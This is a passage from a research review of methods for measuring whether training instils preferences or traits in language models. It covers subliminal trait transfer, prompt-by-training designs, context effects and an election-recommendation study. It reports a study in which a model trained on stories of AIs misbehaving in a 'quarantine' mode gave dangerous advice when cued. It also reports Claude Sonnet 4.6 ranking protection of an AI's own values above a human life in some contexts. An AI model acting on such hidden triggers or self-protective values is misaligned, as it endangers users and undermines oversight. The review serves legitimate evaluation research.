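The final test was a forced choice in which students saw six photographs, one of each animal, and answered questions such as "Which image would you keep?" with a letter. Each animal appeared equally often in each position, so a bias towards the letter A could not favour the panda. In the strongest result, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the control student chose the panda in 30.50% of tests and the student of the panda-loving teacher chose it in 40.42%. Chance is 16.7%, so comparing the second student with chance rather than the control would have put the effect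 of training at about 24 percentage points instead of 10.

Hatami and colleagues also checked whether the students could still tell the animals apart, because a student that had become worse at recognising lions might pick the panda more often without favouring it. When asked to find a named animal, the students they checked chose correctly in at least 99.8% of tests, so confusion about the animals can't explain their shift. But these students were trained on numbers that the teachers had sampled at random, while the panda result came from teachers that always wrote their most likely number. With random sampling, the panda effect was only 1.6 points.

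In some experiments, Tang and colleagues used a "placebo" teacher fine-tuned on documents that didn't mention animals. They also measured the probability of the target animal's name after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where it would be out of place. Transfer was much stronger on questions about preferences than on these prompts, so the students probably hadn't just become more likely to write "bear" everywhere.

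### When the data insult the animal

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences. An animal-loving teacher, again GPT-4.1 nano, and a control teacher without a system prompt paraphrased the same sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the researchers fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

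The two teachers worked from the same sentences, so subject matter can't explain the result. Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins named dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control students did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2.1 points for wolves.

In a further test, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins. Its students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control students. Training on text about dolphins is unlikely to explain this difference by itself, because the control students were also trained on insults to dolphins and did not name dolphins significantly more often than the starting model (34.4% of answers, compared with 31.8%).

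The study's question-by-question comparison uses the difference in shares for each question j:

d_j = p_trait,j − p_control,j

The spread of these differences gives the margin of error. Pairing the answers by question makes the comparison more precise because the wording of a question affects which animals the students name. "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" might produce more wolf answers from either student than "Name your favorite animal". Suppose the share of wolf answers has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, while the difference between the students has a standard deviation of only 5. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a standard error of 4 points, and pairing them would reduce it to 0.7.

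### A grid of teachers and animals

Some animals may become more popular whatever the training data are. To detect this, researchers can train one student for each of several animals and measure every animal in every student. The results form a confusion matrix, in which each row is a student and each column an animal. In this invented example, the figures are changes from the starting model in percentage points:

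| Teacher's favourite | Owl | Dragon | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | **+30** | +14 | +1 |
| Dragon | +5 | **+26** | +3 |
| Wolf | +4 | +12 | **+7** |

If training passes on the teacher's favourite, the bold figures on the diagonal should be larger than the others. Preference for dragons rose by 26 points in the student whose teacher preferred dragons, but also by 12 and 14 points in students whose teachers preferred something else, so only about half of that gain is specific to the dragon teacher. The gain for owls is mostly specific to the owl teacher, because preference for owls rose by only 4 or 5 points in the other students.

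A simple statistical model separates these effects:

change in cell (i, j) = m + r_i + c_j + γ × [i = j] + noise

Here m is the overall average, r_i is student i's tendency to name all the listed animals more often, and c_j is animal j's tendency to rise in every student. The term [i = j] is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ measures the extra rise when the animal is the teacher's favourite. When the grid is complete, the best estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells. In the example, this is 21 − 6.5 = 14.5 points.

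The matrix also discourages selective reporting. A researcher who trains ten students and publishes only the three that worked can make a weak effect look reliable, but a full matrix includes the failures. The matrix must include enough animals for a useful significance test. If the researcher tests γ by shuffling which teacher belongs to which column, three animals allow only six arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. Five animals allow 120 arrangements, so the p-value can fall below 0.01.

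Because shares add up to 100%, the grid can exaggerate how specific the effect is. A large gain for owls lowers the other shares in the row, which raises γ. A control student whose teacher had no favourite avoids this problem, so the two kinds of control work best together.

### What happened in the replications

The animal-numbers experiment has become a standard test. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, uses it with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 10,000 samples of filtered numbers and 50 free-form questions. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on the same two models and Ministral 8B. For each of ten animals, they trained five students along with matching control students, and they collected 5,000 answers from each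 student.

The replication confirmed the general finding in Qwen, but its starting model named dragons more often than the one in the original experiment. Training also raised that rate by more percentage points, though not necessarily by more in proportion to the starting rate. A researcher who compared the new students with the original published baseline would therefore have mistaken part of the difference between the two laboratories for an effect of training.

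Training made students name some of their teachers' favorite animals more often, but in Qwen, students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did. Training had a smaller effect in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. In Qwen, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that loved Trump mentioned him in about 78%.

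Van der Weijden and colleagues also examined the answers' content and found that training had changed how Qwen answered as well as which animal it named. Control students gave a clean answer to the animal question about 99% of the time, but students of animal-loving teachers did so only about 50% of the time. Some of their other answers stated the preference outside the requested format. Qwen usually refused 20–25% of questions about politicians, but it refused less often after training on trait data. Fewer refusals could explain part of a rise in a politician's share, but they couldn't account for a jump to 78%.

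A forced choice avoids two kinds of error that matching words in open answers can cause. Nief and colleagues note that students of wolf-loving teachers often answer "wolverine", which their software doesn't count as a wolf. Matching can also count the wrong animal. A program that searches for the letters "dragon" would also count "dragonfly", and both were among the ten animals in the reproduction.

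A failed transfer is hard to interpret. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, while *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students built on the same model named the target animal nearly 100% of the time after training on numbers from prompted teachers. The second study used three times as many training examples and half the learning rate, among other differences. Its main measure is the change from the starting model, without subtracting the change in a control student, but general drift could hardly make several students each name a different target animal nearly 100% of the time.

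The results also depend on the training method. Most of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues' cat students named cats in 39.0% of answers at rank 8, but in only 1.4% at rank 128. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights. Ministral's results are therefore better evidence about one training setup than about whether the model can acquire preferences this way.

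### Why 10,000 answers can be a small sample

The paraphrase study's 10,000 answers per model came from only 50 questions. If a student's gain varies from question to question, collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't reduce that variation. For Q questions with n answers each, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

√( (σ² + 2p(1 − p)/n) / Q )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true gain between questions and p is the choice share, taken as roughly equal in the two models. Suppose σ is 10 points and p is 20%:

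| Questions | Answers to each | Answers per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.9 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers barely reduces the error, while using four times as many questions cuts it by 40% without requiring more answers. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points, which is far too low.

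Even a precise measurement of one student may not apply to another trained the same way. A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the initial values of the added weights. The teacher's numbers are also a random sample, and another sample might transmit the preference better or worse. Nief and colleagues found that the dataset seed explained most of the variation in their results, and the training seed much less.

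In their reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students for each animal, all on the same set of numbers. Their confidence intervals therefore reflect variation between training seeds but not between datasets, which may be larger. Suppose the effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets and 3 points between training runs. Five students trained on one dataset would appear to give a standard error of 1.3 points, when the real uncertainty about a new dataset is about 10. Training the five students on five different datasets would reduce that uncertainty to 4.7 points with the same amount of training.

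The panda result has a similar limitation. Its 95% interval, from 7.8 to 12.1 points, comes from resampling the test examples, so it doesn't show how much another pair of students would differ. The 1,200 tests also reused only 60 photographs. The panda effect was the largest of 48, which covered four models, six animals and two ways of generating the numbers. The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so repeating the experiment would probably find a smaller effect.

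The number of different animals tested also limits how certain a claim about preferences in general can be. When Cloud and colleagues compared students built on different models, they used a different animal for each of the five or more runs in a setting, so the error bars included the variation between animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues count each animal or person as one replication and warn against reading a single narrow interval as an independent discovery.

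### Training on the test questions

In the subliminal learning experiments, the student models are never trained on preference questions. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B directly on such questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, an experiment they call "utility control". They used 10,196 questions for training and another 2,550, in the same format, for testing.

Separate test questions rule out simple memorisation, but a model could still answer them correctly by learning a score for each outcome. If the questions used the 500 outcomes from the main study, each outcome would appear in about 41 training questions. A model could learn from these that the assembly likes one outcome and dislikes another, and then correctly answer a new question comparing the two. It wouldn't need a broader tendency, such as a concern for fairness, that would carry over to outcomes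 it had never seen.

Success in this experiment shows that training can rewrite a model's stated preferences, which was the experiment's purpose. It is weaker evidence of a general trait, because the training directly rewarded the behaviour that the test measures. Hatami and colleagues studied both models trained on the tested behaviour and models that were not. Their panda-loving teacher was trained on preference questions with the same wordings as the test, and chose the panda 100% of the time in new photographs, compared with 17% for the control teacher. The students, which had seen only shapes and numbers in training, shifted by at most 10 percentage points. Their shift is smaller but more surprising, because nothing in their training rewarded choosing a panda.

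A high score on the test can also be a poor predictor of what else training has changed. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents about people who love bears and varied how the documents expressed that love. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference for bears than third-person statements did, but the teacher passed less of it on to its students. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about the same but substantially reduced how much of it the students picked up.

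To look for a broader trait after utility control, a researcher could leave some outcomes out of training, or replace the two lettered options with an open question. Training a control model on the same 10,196 questions, with the assembly's votes shuffled between them, would also help, because the control would get the same practice at choosing letters without learning what the assembly favours.

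## How can a trained trait be told apart from the effect of a prompt or context?

A number in the prompt can change which animal a model names as its favourite, without any training. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the system prompt "You love the number 23" and asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

To find such numbers, Zur and colleagues told the model that it loved a certain animal, asked for its favourite, and looked for the number with the highest probability of appearing in the animal's place. They then replaced the animal in the prompt with that number. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, but the size of the effect varied widely. With the number 087, "owl" started at a probability of 1% and rose only far enough to be among the five most likely answers. Their explanation for the effect is that a model computes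 scores for tens of thousands of tokens from an internal state with only a few thousand dimensions. Some tokens therefore have to share directions in that state, so raising the score of one also raises the scores of those that share its directions.

The prompt doesn't mention cats, so a tester who read it would have no reason to distrust the result. If the tester compared this prompted model with an unprompted starting model, the 89-point rise would look like the result of very successful training.

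### Crossing the model with the prompt

Testing both models without a prompt avoids this mistake, but it leaves open whether the trait survives in a product that has a system prompt. A crossed design answers both questions by giving the starting model and the trained model the same set of prompts. In this invented example, training has made a model favour owls:

| Prompt | Starting model | Trained model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
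|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 30 | 1.79 |
| Supporting ("You love owls") | 60% | 85% | 25 | 1.33 |
| Opposing ("You dislike owls") | 3% | 25% | 22 | 2.38 |

The row without a prompt shows the trained trait, and the starting model's column shows what the prompts do on their own. The supporting prompt raises the starting model's owl share to 60%, which is higher than the trained model's share without a prompt. The row with the opposing prompt shows whether training still makes a difference when the instructions oppose the trait.

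The design also shows whether training and the prompt affect each other. If L_before(p) and L_after(p) are the owl's log-odds in the two models with prompt p, and 0 stands for no prompt, the interaction is

[L_after(p) − L_before(p)] − [L_after(0) − L_before(0)]

An interaction of zero means training adds the same amount to the log-odds with or without the prompt. The interaction for the opposing prompt in the table is 2.38 − 1.79, or about 0.59.

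That figure is positive even though the gain fell from 30 percentage points to 22. If training had also added 1.79 to the log-odds under the opposing prompt, the owl's share would have risen from 3% to only 16%, a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 22 points, so the trait's effect on the odds was larger under the opposing prompt, even though a user would see fewer owls.

The shares describe what users will encounter, while the log-odds are a better guide to whether the effects of training and the prompt are additive. A report should give all six shares. It should claim that a prompt weakened a trait only if the gain shrinks on both scales, or else name the scale. The direction of the effect is the same on both scales, because a higher share always means higher log-odds.

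Additional prompts make the design more convincing. A neutral prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", shows whether having any system prompt at all affects the result. Using several wordings of each prompt keeps one odd phrase from determining the result. An opposing prompt about another animal, such as "You dislike cats", checks whether the trained model still follows instructions. If training had made the model ignore its system prompt, the owl trait would also look persistent. The comparison still needs a control model to show which part of the training data was responsible.

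### Thinking and feeling

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, used a crossed design on four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one variant of each model towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) and another towards "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), which are opposed preferences in the Myers–Briggs personality typology.

Liu and colleagues used 12,159 pairs of replies as training data, with each pair answering the same instruction in two styles. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the chosen reply and less likely to give the rejected one. They swapped the chosen and rejected replies to produce the other variant. Because both variants trained on the same texts, a difference between them can't come from the topics.

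They then tested the starting models and the variants on a range of tasks, with no prompt and with a short instruction to use one of the two styles. The table shows four results for the Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B. The opposing prompt is an instruction to decide by objective logic and consistency. The changes in log-odds are calculated from the shares.

| Answer measured | No prompt: starting → trained | Thinking prompt: starting → trained | Change in log-odds: no prompt / Thinking prompt |
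|---|---|---|---|
| Judges an indirect reply "unclear" | 23.9% → 72.4% | 3.3% → 33.2% | +2.12 / +2.69 |
| Picks the machine it has seen tried less often | 74.3% → 31.3% | 78.6% → 66.3% | −1.85 / −0.62 |
| Picks the riskier lottery | 54.5% → 69.7% | 22.9% → 24.4% | +0.65 / +0.08 |
| Picks the "Feeling" answer on a questionnaire | 63.0% → 82.6% | 8.7% → 10.9% | +1.02 / +0.25 |

In the test with indirect replies, the model reads an answer such as "I just had lunch" to the question "Are you hungry?" and has to say whether the speaker means yes, no, a conditional yes, or something unclear. Whether the opposing prompt shrinks the effect of training on this test depends on the scale, since the effect falls from 48.5 to 29.9 points but grows in log-odds. In the other three tests, the effect shrinks on both scales.

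The prompt nearly erased the trait on the questionnaire, the most direct measure of it, leaving a difference of one answer out of 46 between the trained and starting models. One possible reason is that the prompt explicitly names the Thinking preference, which the questionnaire tests, but gives no direct instruction on how to read an indirect reply. A test that resembles the prompt may therefore underestimate how much of a trait survives.

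Across all tasks and models, Liu and colleagues made 138 comparisons with an opposing prompt. They classified 73.9% as "retained" and 26.1% as "reversed", and concluded that opposing instructions do not readily override trained tendencies. But their classification rule measures both shifts relative to the starting model without a prompt, so it mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

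The lottery results show how the rule can mislead. The Feeling variant chose the riskier lottery 69.7% of the time without the Thinking prompt and 24.4% with it. The rule counts this as a reversal because the unprompted starting model's rate, 54.5%, lies between the two. But the Thinking prompt alone lowered the starting model's rate to 22.9%. With the same prompt, the trained model still chose the riskier lottery slightly more often, so the prompt almost eliminated the effect of training but did not reverse it.

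The rule can also count a trait as retained when the effect of training disappears under a prompt. Training Llama 3.2 3B towards Thinking reduced its choices of the riskier lottery from 54.5% to 50.7%, but with a Feeling prompt, the starting and trained models both chose it 23.0% of the time. The rule also counts cases where the choices never shifted. Both Llama models always took the earlier of two payments, whatever their training or prompt, which adds four "retained" comparisons.

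Comparing the two models under the same prompt gives a clearer result. In the published figures for the text-interpretation tasks, training moved answers in the same direction with and without the opposing prompt in 41 of 42 comparisons. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, 33 of the 42 count as retained. Many of these shifts are only a point or two, so some could be due to chance. In the decision tasks, prompts sometimes removed the difference between the models. Thinking training raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate of buying in one stock-trading task from 14% to 37%, but with a Feeling prompt both models bought 0% of the time.

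The study's main claim is that training can leave tendencies which survive an opposing instruction. We think the evidence for this is stronger than the 73.9% suggests for interpretation, and weaker for decisions. It is less clear what those tendencies are. The Feeling variant called three quarters of indirect replies unclear, and its accuracy on that task fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, so it may have learned to avoid definite answers rather than to show empathy. Each variant came from one training run, so the figures don't show how much another run would differ.

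### Training changes how strongly prompts act

Subtracting a prompt's effect on the starting model from the trained model's result can replace part of the crossed design only if the interaction is zero. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it often isn't.

Zhou and colleagues gave forced choices between A and B to seven pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after training. Each prompt described a person, and two versions of the prompt differed in one attribute, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. The researchers measured how much this change moved the log-odds of A over B. Depending on the pair, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size before training.

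Suppose a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the owl in the starting model, and training makes the model three times as responsive to prompts. The same prompt then adds 3. A tester who subtracts 1 to remove the prompt's effect would be left with 2 and report a strong trained preference for owls, even though the model has none.

One correction factor for each model wouldn't solve this either. In the open model OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The later DPO stage changed the effects more evenly. Zhou and colleagues measured the stages separately in three models. Compared with assuming no change, a single multiplier left 22–31% of the error for DPO, but 63–97% for the earlier fine-tuning. Most of these comparisons cover the whole step from a raw text predictor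 to a chatbot, so a small fine-tuning run may alter responsiveness much less. Running the starting model with every prompt avoids having to guess the size of the change.

### How far does context move an untrained tendency?

A context can affect a model's choices without telling it what to prefer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same pairwise choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and in a "neutral" version with only the question. The models saw the options in both orders and could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

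In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which country has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each question and each pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed significantly. On Llama 3.3 70B they compared the result with two smaller changes:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
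| The writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Temperature made a significant difference in 5% of comparisons, about what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. The writing task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons across all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive and Llama 3.1 8B the least.

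The second experiment followed Mazeika and colleagues' method for measuring utilities, with 50 outcomes that included deaths averted, sums of money and an AI being shut down. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts (average rank correlation 0.96), but on average 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings, preventing changes to an AI's own values came above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay. This was true for two regions when the task was a video blog, and for none in the other contexts.

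Trhlik and colleagues also measured how many times more one outcome was worth than another by dividing their utilities. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat overstates the instability, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed, and a ratio becomes erratic when its denominator is near zero. The ratios in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

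These results seem to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that utilities stayed stable when they translated the questions, reworded them, or put unrelated text, such as long software logs, before them. Two differences could reconcile the studies.

Unrelated text makes the prompt longer without changing the answer's purpose, whereas a Reddit post or a news article has its own audience and conventions, so a different choice may suit it better. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. For example, a model that chooses "cooler" countries for a video blog may be choosing what the blog's viewers would like.

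The studies also measure stability differently. Mazeika and colleagues measured how closely whole sets of utilities agree, and by that measure the new results are stable too. With 50 outcomes, however, a rank correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a typical (root mean square) shift of about four places per outcome. A shift of that size is minor when testing whether a model prefers a cure for Alzheimer's to a nuclear war, but it matters a great deal when testing whether training moved one outcome up by three places.

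The neutral version, which asked the bare question without a stated task, was not a more reliable baseline. All five models leaned more towards the Global North with it than they did on average across contexts, and more towards the Global South in the video blog. The neutral version therefore describes only one situation among many. To claim that a trait holds in general, a researcher should test the starting and trained models in several contexts and compare how much training increased the trait with how much the trait varies between contexts.

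*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured personality scores instead of pairwise choices. The researchers told each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job. The model then rated its agreement with statements from a standard Big Five questionnaire, with each trait scored out of 60. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for some traits rose by up to 10 points in certain places, while GPT-4o mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points.

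The prompt told the models to consider the situation, but a language model cannot lose a job, so the shifts may mainly reflect role-play. A persona prompt can change a model's self-reports without changing its behavior. The models tested are also older ones.

Yu and colleagues also tested AutoGen, a software framework that wraps a model in its own instructions and turns it into an agent. AutoGen ran on GPT-4o mini, but its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. The weights were the same with and without the framework, so the difference must have come from what the framework added.

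### Traits that appear only with a cue

Some trained tendencies stay mostly hidden until the prompt contains a cue. A test without the cue then underestimates the effect of training, and a test with it can make the tendency look like an effect of the prompt.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, produced an example while trying to keep bad behaviour confined to one context. They worked with NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, and proceeded in four steps:

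1. They invented a new token to mark a special "quarantine" mode. Because the token was new, the model had no associations with it.
2. They trained the model on documents describing AI systems that behave badly in this mode and normally outside it.
3. They taught the model to hold conversations, then fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice. The system prompt always contained the new token.
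4. They tested the model without the token, using another language model to judge its free-text answers.

With the ordinary prompt "You are an AI assistant", the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of answers. A comparison model without the special documents did so in 49%, so the confinement partly worked. O'Brien and colleagues then added "in quarantine mode", "in simulation mode" or "in sandbox mode" to the prompt. None of these phrases contained the invented token.

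| Prompt | Before fine-tuning on dangerous advice | After |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0% | 21% |
| "Sandbox" | 0% | 38% |
| "Simulation" | 0% | 43% |
| "Quarantine" | 0% | 51% |

Before the fine-tuning, the model gave no dangerous advice even with the cues, so the prompt alone can't explain the behavior. The training alone can't explain it either, because the rate of dangerous advice in the trained model is 21% without a cue and 51% with the word "quarantine". The additional 30 points require both the training and the cue, so there is no single answer to what fraction of the 51% is due to training.

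This is a pure interaction, and the crossed design detects it only if one of its prompts contains the cue. A tester unaware of the quarantine documents would have little reason to try the word. The cue also doesn't have to closely match the original. In related experiments that used reinforcement learning, a prompt denying that the model was in the special mode often still brought out the bad behaviour, though this varied widely between training runs.

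Even the format of a question can become a cue. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on requests for advice that included formatting rules, such as a ban on exclamation marks. When they added similar rules to test questions, the models misbehaved more often, even though the prompt didn't mention quarantine.

Forced-choice tests often use a distinctive format, a list of lettered options. A model that learned a preference from lettered questions, as in Mazeika and colleagues' utility control, might show it mainly when the options are lettered. A researcher can check for this by repeating the test with the system prompt and layout from training, with similar wording, and with neither. Adding an unrelated phrase such as "in garden mode" would show whether any unusual mode has the same effect. If the trait appears only under some of these prompts, the researcher should describe it as conditional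 on them.

### When the tester can't see the whole prompt

With a commercial model, outsiders usually can't run the starting model or read everything in the context. This limits what an October 2026 election study can show. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI whom to vote for in the US midterms, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Convovo used the API, the interface through which developers build on a model, and let both models search the web.

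The question named the race but listed no candidates, so it was an open question with a demand for a choice. Convovo asked it three times for each of 479 races. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts behind the headline figures:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

When they named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time (75% of all its answers) and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time (66% of all its answers). These opposite leanings are far too large to be sampling noise, but they could come from the models' weights, the web pages each model found, or instructions added by the company.

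Grok and GPT searched differently. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action appeared in 23% of Grok's answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

To find out how much the search mattered, Parikh switched it off for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's leaning is "in the weights", while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

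The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, because its leaning persisted without any web pages. The conclusion about Grok is weaker, because a refusal doesn't show that a model has no leaning. The same problem appears in a larger test. 林 reports that, without search and with names and parties listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT.

Unlike the main study, the tests also did not allow search and did list the candidates. Grok may have refused because it had no sources to cite, or because a list of names and parties made the question look more like a request for an endorsement. Listing the candidates with search on would help separate these explanations.

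Even then, the effects of weights and search would be hard to separate, because training shapes the search terms a model uses. IBTimes UK reports that GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes and crime. A trained leaning could therefore affect recommendations through the search results. A crossed design could test this by giving both models the pages that GPT found and then the pages that Grok found. If the recommendations depended mainly on which pages the models received, a model's search terms would matter more than how it interpreted the pages.

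UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is enough for roughly two pages of instructions. The extra tokens may have nothing to do with politics, but as long as they are there, nobody outside the company can observe Grok without a prompt.

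When Convovo asked the same question in the consumer apps, ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI replied that the study had tested a developer interface with a prompt that required a recommendation, which isn't what people experience in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT aims to be objective by default and should not lean in either political direction. The first point fairly describes what most users see, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model leans. Parikh said that simple prompts got the apps to make recommendations that largely matched the study's.

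An app can also add context that differs between users. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a study in which 160 US users asked ChatGPT the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Comparing the two memory-off answers shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary without it. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory.

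With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, though the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, so the difference lay in what the answers emphasised. When two options are nearly tied, even a shift this small could change the pick in a forced choice. Testers who use an app should therefore switch memory off and repeat the question from several accounts, or they may measure their own conversation history along with the model.

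## Do forced choices predict what a model does?

A model that picks owls more often after training might also recommend owl charities and try harder on reports about owls, or it might only name owls when asked for a favourite. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test, such as a model's advice or the quality of its work. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises.

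A test can be reliable, giving about the same score every time, and still predict nothing. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank possible donation recipients both by preference and alphabetically. The alphabetical rankings were almost perfect but did not correlate with the preferences.

Low reliability, on the other hand, does limit prediction. In classical test theory,

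observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose a model's choices and its effort truly correlate at 0.8. If the choice test has a reliability of 0.95 but the measure of effort has only 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.35. A weak result may therefore reflect a noisy measure of behaviour and not a fault in the choices.

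### The same values in the abstract and in a dilemma

*Mind the Gap* compares two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. For the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model which of two values should take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair in five wordings and ranked the values by how often the model chose them.

The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. They started with 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each one into ten detailed situations, including one where the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma offers two actions, and a language model labelled the values that support each action. When a tested model picks an action, the values that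 support it get a win and the values that support the other action get a loss. Elo ratings turn these results into a ranking.

The researchers then varied whether the models could answer that the options were equal or that it depends. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Where models could answer neutrally | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
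| Abstract questions only | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models were the same in all three rows. The format alone can change the correlation. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness and privacy above creativity and adaptability but has no preference within either pair, and in the dilemmas it happens to rank them truthfulness, privacy, creativity, adaptability. The rank correlation is 1 if its forced abstract answers break both ties the same way, and 0.6 if they break both the other way. A habit unrelated to values, such as always choosing the more cautious-sounding option, could also break ties the same way in both the abstract answers and the dilemmas, which would raise the correlation.

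Allowing neutral answers removes many of these arbitrary picks, which is how the researchers explain the rise to 0.7. But it can also distort a ranking. If a model picks creativity over one value and answers neutrally in all of creativity's other comparisons, creativity has a 100% win rate and ranks above truthfulness, even if truthfulness wins 14 of its 15 decisive comparisons.

When the dilemmas allowed a neutral answer, many models usually gave one. The low correlations in the last row are therefore based on the small share of answers that were decisive, and they don't show that the models chose against their stated values. The comparison in the middle row is narrower but more useful. It tests whether the priorities a model commits to voluntarily also appear when it has to choose.

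The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into the system prompt and told the model to follow it strictly in the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, including in every Claude model they tested. The models may have ignored the instruction, or they may have read the dilemmas differently from the model that labelled the values. In the second case, even a model that followed its ranking would get a low score.

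Even the revealed ranking comes only from choices in stories that already spell out both actions. A model actually monitoring a clinical trial would have to notice the problem and think of the options itself.

### Personas that change the questionnaire but not the task

With a persona prompt, the researcher knows in advance which trait should change. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 models, from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They used rating questionnaires for the Big Five traits and for self-regulation, so their results bear on forced choice only indirectly. They paired two personas with two tasks:

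- With an agreeable persona, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from the user. Changing its answer to match counted as sycophancy.
- With a self-regulated persona, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. Turning over more cards counted as risk-taking.

Han and colleagues used logistic regressions to test whether the scores revealed which runs had a persona:

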